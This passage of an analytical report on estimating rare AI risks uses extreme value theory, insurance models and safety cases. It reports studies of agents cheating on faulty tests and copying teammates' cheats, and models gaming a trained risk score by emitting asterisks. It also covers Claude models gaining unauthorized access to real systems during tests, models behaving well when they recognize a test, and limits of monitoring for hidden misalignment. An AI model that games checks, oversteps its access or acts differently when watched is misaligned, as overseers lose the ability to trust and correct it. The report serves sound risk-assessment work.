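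This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game with strict instructions, and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, which were scored by the chance of an offensive first word. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 WildChat test sets. In the password game, the highest leak probability fell by a factor of about 400, far less than under the main procedure. The trained models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

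A 3.2-fold reduction in squared error still leaves large forecast errors. On one WildChat test set, where the reduction was 5.2-fold, better than on most, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 30 to a factor of about 4. Sampling noise limits how much training can reduce the error. Even a perfectly straight tail with the same spread would have reduced the squared error only about 6-fold on WildChat.

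### Can the risk score still be trusted?

Goodhart's law suggests that a risk score may stop measuring risk once a developer trains a model to lower it. In the password game, the score was the probability that the first word fragment of the reply would be the password. A model could lower this score and still reveal the password by writing a short introduction first.

Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge this risk and recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training. They generated 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it appeared only after the first fragment. The trained model never revealed it, which is good evidence that training hadn't just postponed the leaks. But by the rule of three, 8,064 replies without a leak would show only that the leak rate was below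 about 1 in 2,700, even if the replies were independent. The check therefore can't confirm the far lower probabilities implied by the risk score.

They also tried five forecasting methods not used in training, including a generalized Pareto fit. In the password game with strict instructions, the squared errors of these forecasts fell by factors of 153 to 632 at the two model sizes tested, so training had changed the tail in a way that helped other forecasting methods too. But all five methods used the same risk score, so this test could not show whether that score still measured the danger.

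The first training runs on WildChat prompts made the models useless, but a developer who looked only at risk scores and forecasts would have considered the training a success. The researchers had put the penalty for changing the model in the wrong place, at the start of its private reasoning instead of the start of its reply. The trained models learned to start their replies with asterisks, and most of the replies the researchers examined consisted of asterisks. Such a reply doesn't begin with an offensive word, so the risk scores fell enormously and the forecasts became more accurate. The five other forecasting methods also improved in every run.

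A useful check therefore has to cover something other than the trained score, such as complete replies to both harmful and ordinary requests. The developer must also keep that check out of training, or the model may learn to satisfy it in the same way.

Even with these checks, developers still need to know what to train on. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models on new passwords, layouts and prompts, but only of the kinds used in training. A developer who doesn't know that users will send specially optimized strings can't include them in the training sets, and these experiments provide no evidence that the model would become predictable on such strings without that training. Training also requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs, so Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many later forecasts from small evaluation sets.

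## What can these estimates say about catastrophic AI risk?

A forecast of a model's worst response covers only the first step towards a catastrophe. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, people will die only if that person wants to use them, has the skill and materials to follow them, and is not stopped.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) split the risk from an AI agent into three factors, adapting a formula that banks use for loans. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt it would lose and by the amount owed. For an agent, the factors are the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and the "blast radius", or how much of the world the action can affect.

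The methods described so far estimate only the probability of a harmful response or action. Suppose a model will give dangerous instructions in 1,000 of its next billion uses, one recipient in 10,000 would try to carry out an attack, and one attempt in 100 would succeed. The expected number of attacks is then

1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.001

All three numbers are uncertain. Suppose the first is typically wrong by a factor of 50, like Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk, and the other two by a factor of 100 each. If the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2,000. A perfect forecast of the model's responses would reduce this only to about 670.

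Multiplying averages can also give too low an estimate, because the people who are best at getting dangerous answers may be the most able to use them. Suppose 1% of users are 100 times as likely as the rest to get the instructions, and 100 times as likely to carry out an attack once they have them. Multiplying the average probabilities for all users would then understate the risk by a factor of about 25.

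### Is a catastrophe like a very large flood?

The best argument for extrapolating is that a developer can't avoid making some estimate. Anyone who releases a model has judged the risk to be acceptable, and a written forecast at least lets others check that judgement. Developers of widely used models also have a much larger and more recent record of the conditions their systems will face than flood engineers do. OpenAI already uses past conversations to forecast common kinds of misbehaviour.

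Extrapolation suits some threats fairly well, such as a chatbot revealing how to make a weapon. Many people send queries, each query has an elicitation probability, and the worst query's probability is the maximum of many draws.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the people responsible for it and they can't stop it, is different because nobody has a record of smaller losses of control to extrapolate from. It might also happen only once, after a decision by a single model. A tester could instead score ordinary misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task, but the forecast would be relevant only if ordinary misbehaviour and loss of control had the same causes and lay on the same scale.

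Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect sudden changes with extreme value theory. In the paper's toy model, losses are zero until some property of a system, such as its computing power, passes a critical value. The system then jumps to a new state, and the losses can be very large. Perrier argues that these losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution under suitable assumptions.

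Those assumptions largely determine the answer. In one version, the loss is proportional to how far the property has passed the critical value, so the losses have a heavy tail only if the property does. Perrier has no data on either. A tester who had seen only systems below the critical value would have recorded only losses of zero, and couldn't tell from them where the jump occurs or how large it is.

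Some real incidents look like near-misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

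These incidents are hard to turn into a rate because the result depends on which transcripts count as opportunities for such an incident. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower.

The incidents weren't independent either. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner and left connected to the internet by a configuration error. A forecast based on them would depend as much on how often people misconfigure tests as on how Claude behaves.

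### Failures that spread between agents

Agents that work together can influence one another even without a shared configuration error. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the test.

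When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a teammate's cheat went on to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was 12%.

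This kind of dependence matters most when a catastrophe requires many agents to fail together. Suppose each of 256 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving. If they act independently, the chance that ten or more misbehave is about 2 in 10 trillion. If the first to misbehave always caused at least nine others to do the same, the chance would be about 23%. Testing the agents individually would give the same result in both cases.

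Dependence also makes a large test less informative. If the results of 256 agents in a network have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts implies that they provide about as much information as ten independent results. A tester who treated one run of that network as 256 separate tests would be far too confident.

The 44% figure isn't a general rate of contagion, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A developer therefore has to measure the dependence between agents in the system it plans to release, with the agents working together as they will in use.

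### Models that recognize tests and users who adapt

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, whereas a river's height doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe" and that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of them. Then only 100 of 10,000 tests provide evidence about how it behaves in real use. If all 10,000 are clean, applying the rule of three to all of them gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, but the correct limit, based on those 100 tests, is 3%. Risk scores don't solve the problem, because scores from the other 9,900 tests describe how the model behaves when it recognizes a test. The extreme case is Hilton's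 example of a model that behaves well until a certain date.

More realistic tests would help. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would. But a model can also treat a real system as a simulation. In the four incidents, Anthropic's partner had told the models that they were in a simulation, although the systems they broke into were real. Those cases show that a model can do real damage, but they are poor evidence of what it would do if it knew the damage was real.

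The inputs also change, because users repeat queries that work. Suppose a query that reliably defeats a model's safeguards makes up one in ten million queries. In a million queries, it is expected to appear 0.1 times. If someone publishes it and its share rises to one in 10,000, it is expected to appear 100 times. The model hasn't changed and the overall mix of queries has hardly changed, so two nearly identical distributions can have very different tails.

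Deliberate attackers make this worse because they search for the inputs where a model is weakest, whereas rain doesn't search for the lowest point in a dyke. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a model shared by many firms is an especially attractive target if one attack works against all of them, because the possible gain grows with the number of firms while the cost of the attack stays the same. A forecast based on ordinary use can't account for what attackers may find later.

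### When a few losses make up most of the total

Extreme value theory can also describe the size of losses, which is how insurers have long used it. The score is then an amount of money, and the generalized Pareto distribution describes how far losses go beyond a threshold u. The average excess is the area under the survival function of the excesses:

∫ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) dy = σ/(1 − ξ)

where y runs from zero to infinity and ξ lies between 0 and 1. At ξ = 0 the average is simply σ, and for ξ of 1 or more it is infinite. The next table compares the average with the median excess, which half of the large losses surpass. Its last column gives the average payment from an insurer that covers losses above u but pays no more than 100σ.

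| Tail shape ξ | Median excess | Average excess | Average payment with a limit of 100σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69σ | σ | σ |
| 0.5 | 0.83σ | 2σ | 2.0σ |
| 0.9 | 0.96σ | 10σ | 3.9σ |
| 1 | σ | infinite | 4.6σ |

The median barely changes from row to row. An insurer with a few dozen claims could easily mistake a tail with ξ = 0.9 for one with ξ = 0.5, although the average excess is five times higher at ξ = 0.9, because most samples of that size would contain none of the huge losses that account for the difference.

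A limit on each payment keeps the insurer's average cost finite, but it doesn't reduce the damage. At ξ = 0.9, about 61% of the expected excess lies above a limit of 100σ, and someone other than the insurer has to bear that loss.

Heavy tails also make it hard to predict how large a bad event will become. If losses have an exponential tail, a loss that has already passed the threshold by 100σ will grow by only another σ on average. With a heavy tail of ξ = 0.5, it will grow by another 102σ on average.

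Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, so an infinite average means that the expected loss depends almost entirely on the size of the worst possible loss. Claims data contain little information about that size.

### What insurers know about losses from AI agents

Insurers don't yet have the data to estimate ξ for losses from AI agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that there are no histories of settled claims for such agents. Any estimate of the tail therefore depends on substitutes, such as news reports, test runs or invented portfolios.

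Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see "signs of thickening tails" in a series of cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, saying that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Plaintiffs in a growing number of lawsuits blame AI systems for deaths.

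These cases suggest that the largest losses are growing, but Trout and colleagues did not fit a tail distribution to them. The largest loss tends to rise as incidents become more common, even if the tail stays the same. With ξ = 0.5, four times as many incidents would roughly double the largest loss. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much larger, so severity has probably increased. But a few striking cases can't show whether ξ is 0.5 or 0.9, and the difference would greatly change the price of insurance.

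The evidence on frequency is more encouraging. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. They warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident. Total losses can also rise despite the lower rate if the remaining incidents include a few enormous ones.

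The greatest difficulty for an insurer is that many customers may suffer losses at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of policyholders. Insurers normally reduce risk by selling many policies, because independent losses average out. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the risk that remains when there is also a probability q of a common failure. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

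q(1 − q) × (average loss in a common failure − average loss otherwise)²

Suppose a failure that affects all policyholders at once has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost each of them $1 million on average, while the average loss in other years is $10,000. The expected loss is about $19,900 per policy. The standard deviation is about $98,500 per policy, or about five times the expected loss, and selling more policies can't reduce it. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that selling more policies can't reduce the average of the worst losses below a certain minimum. In their model, only preventing the failure or reducing dependence on the shared AI model lowers that minimum.

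Researchers have proposed several ways to price the risk despite the lack of insurance claims. Xu and colleagues calculate a premium by adding the expected loss to a share of the average of the worst 5% of losses. A heavier tail raises the second part much faster than the first. If losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution starting at zero and the share is a tenth, the second part equals 40% of the expected loss when ξ is 0 and 164% when ξ is 0.9.

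The researchers also tested when to step in before an agent takes a risky action. On records of 1,000 real coding tasks, their controls reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The agents' actions were real, but the researchers assigned each action a loss using their own rules.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes that an agent draw on a fixed reserve each time it takes an action with consequences, such as issuing a refund. The reserve needed to allow half of the agents' requested authority varied 22-fold across four test environments. This suggests that a single price for "AI agent risk" would make little sense, but the costs again came from the terms of a simulated contract.

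| Figure or claim | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| Incidents per unit of use fell about 80% in two years | Public data, noisy and covering only 2023 to 2025 |
| Three companies supply over 80% of deployments | Market data |
| The worst losses are growing | Selected cases and lawsuits, with no fitted tail |
| Controls cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% | Real agent actions, assumed costs |
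| Reserves vary 22-fold between environments | Test runs, contract terms set by the researcher |
| A shared model sets a minimum risk that more policies can't remove | Mathematical result, illustrative numbers |
| Private insurers could cover catastrophes up to about $50 billion | Expert judgement |

Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer almost no insurance for losses above $50 billion, where they place AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control. They argue that governments would have to provide most of the cover for such events. Extreme value theory describes how a heavy tail of losses would affect an insurer, but nobody has yet measured how heavy the tail of AI losses is.

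### Using an estimate in a release decision

Anthropic's risk report has the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its assessment of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) consists of eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough ways harm could happen.

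The report describes the resulting risk of catastrophe as low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had called it "very low" in February. Readers can see that the estimate has gone up, but they can't tell from these words whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and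 relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Doubt about detection matters because much of the reassurance comes from not having seen a problem. Suppose the initial probability that a model is secretly misaligned is 10%, and monitoring then finds nothing. The probability should fall to about 1% if monitoring would have caught the problem 90% of the time, but only to about 5% if it would have caught it half the time. A tail estimate doesn't help with this, because it uses scores from the same monitoring.

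An agreed threshold doesn't settle how high the catastrophic risk is, either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A tail estimate could support a narrower claim within a safety case. For example, a developer might want to show that the next billion queries from ordinary users have at most a 1% chance of including one with an elicitation probability above 50%. Such queries would have to be rarer than one in 100 billion. Even with an evaluation set of a million queries, the developer would have to extrapolate by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of worst-query risk that extrapolated by at most a factor of 900.

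To make even this narrow claim credible, the developer would have to choose the score, model version, users and number of queries before testing. It would have to give an interval for the forecast, with evidence that similar intervals had contained the true value about as often as claimed. It would also have to search for dangerous kinds of query missing from the evaluation set and, for agents, test whole groups working together. After release, it would have to monitor whether the highest scores were rising faster than forecast, and it would need to have decided in advance what result would lead it to withdraw the model.

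The safety case would then need separate evidence about who could use a harmful response, which safeguards would stop them and how much damage they could do. These parts of the argument may be the weakest, as in the example at the start of this section, and more queries to the model won't improve them.

A high forecast is more useful than a low one. If the forecast is high, the developer can delay the release and use importance sampling or a targeted search to find out whether the danger is real. A false alarm wastes time and money. But a low forecast can't justify a release by itself, because a model with a hidden fault may produce the same scores as a safe one.

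Regulators who want to require such estimates have little established guidance to use. NIST's definition of risk combines probability with the magnitude of consequences, but it doesn't specify how to estimate a tail. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't usually make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify.

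Trout and colleagues recommend that insurance authorities, including Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and the US Federal Insurance Office, commission or encourage models of AI catastrophe scenarios. A scenario model describes a particular disaster, such as a fault at a major AI provider, and estimates how far the damage would spread and what it would cost. For an event with no smaller versions on record, this is a more natural approach than extrapolating from a tail fitted to past losses, because experts can examine each step separately, although someone still has to estimate the probability that the disaster begins.
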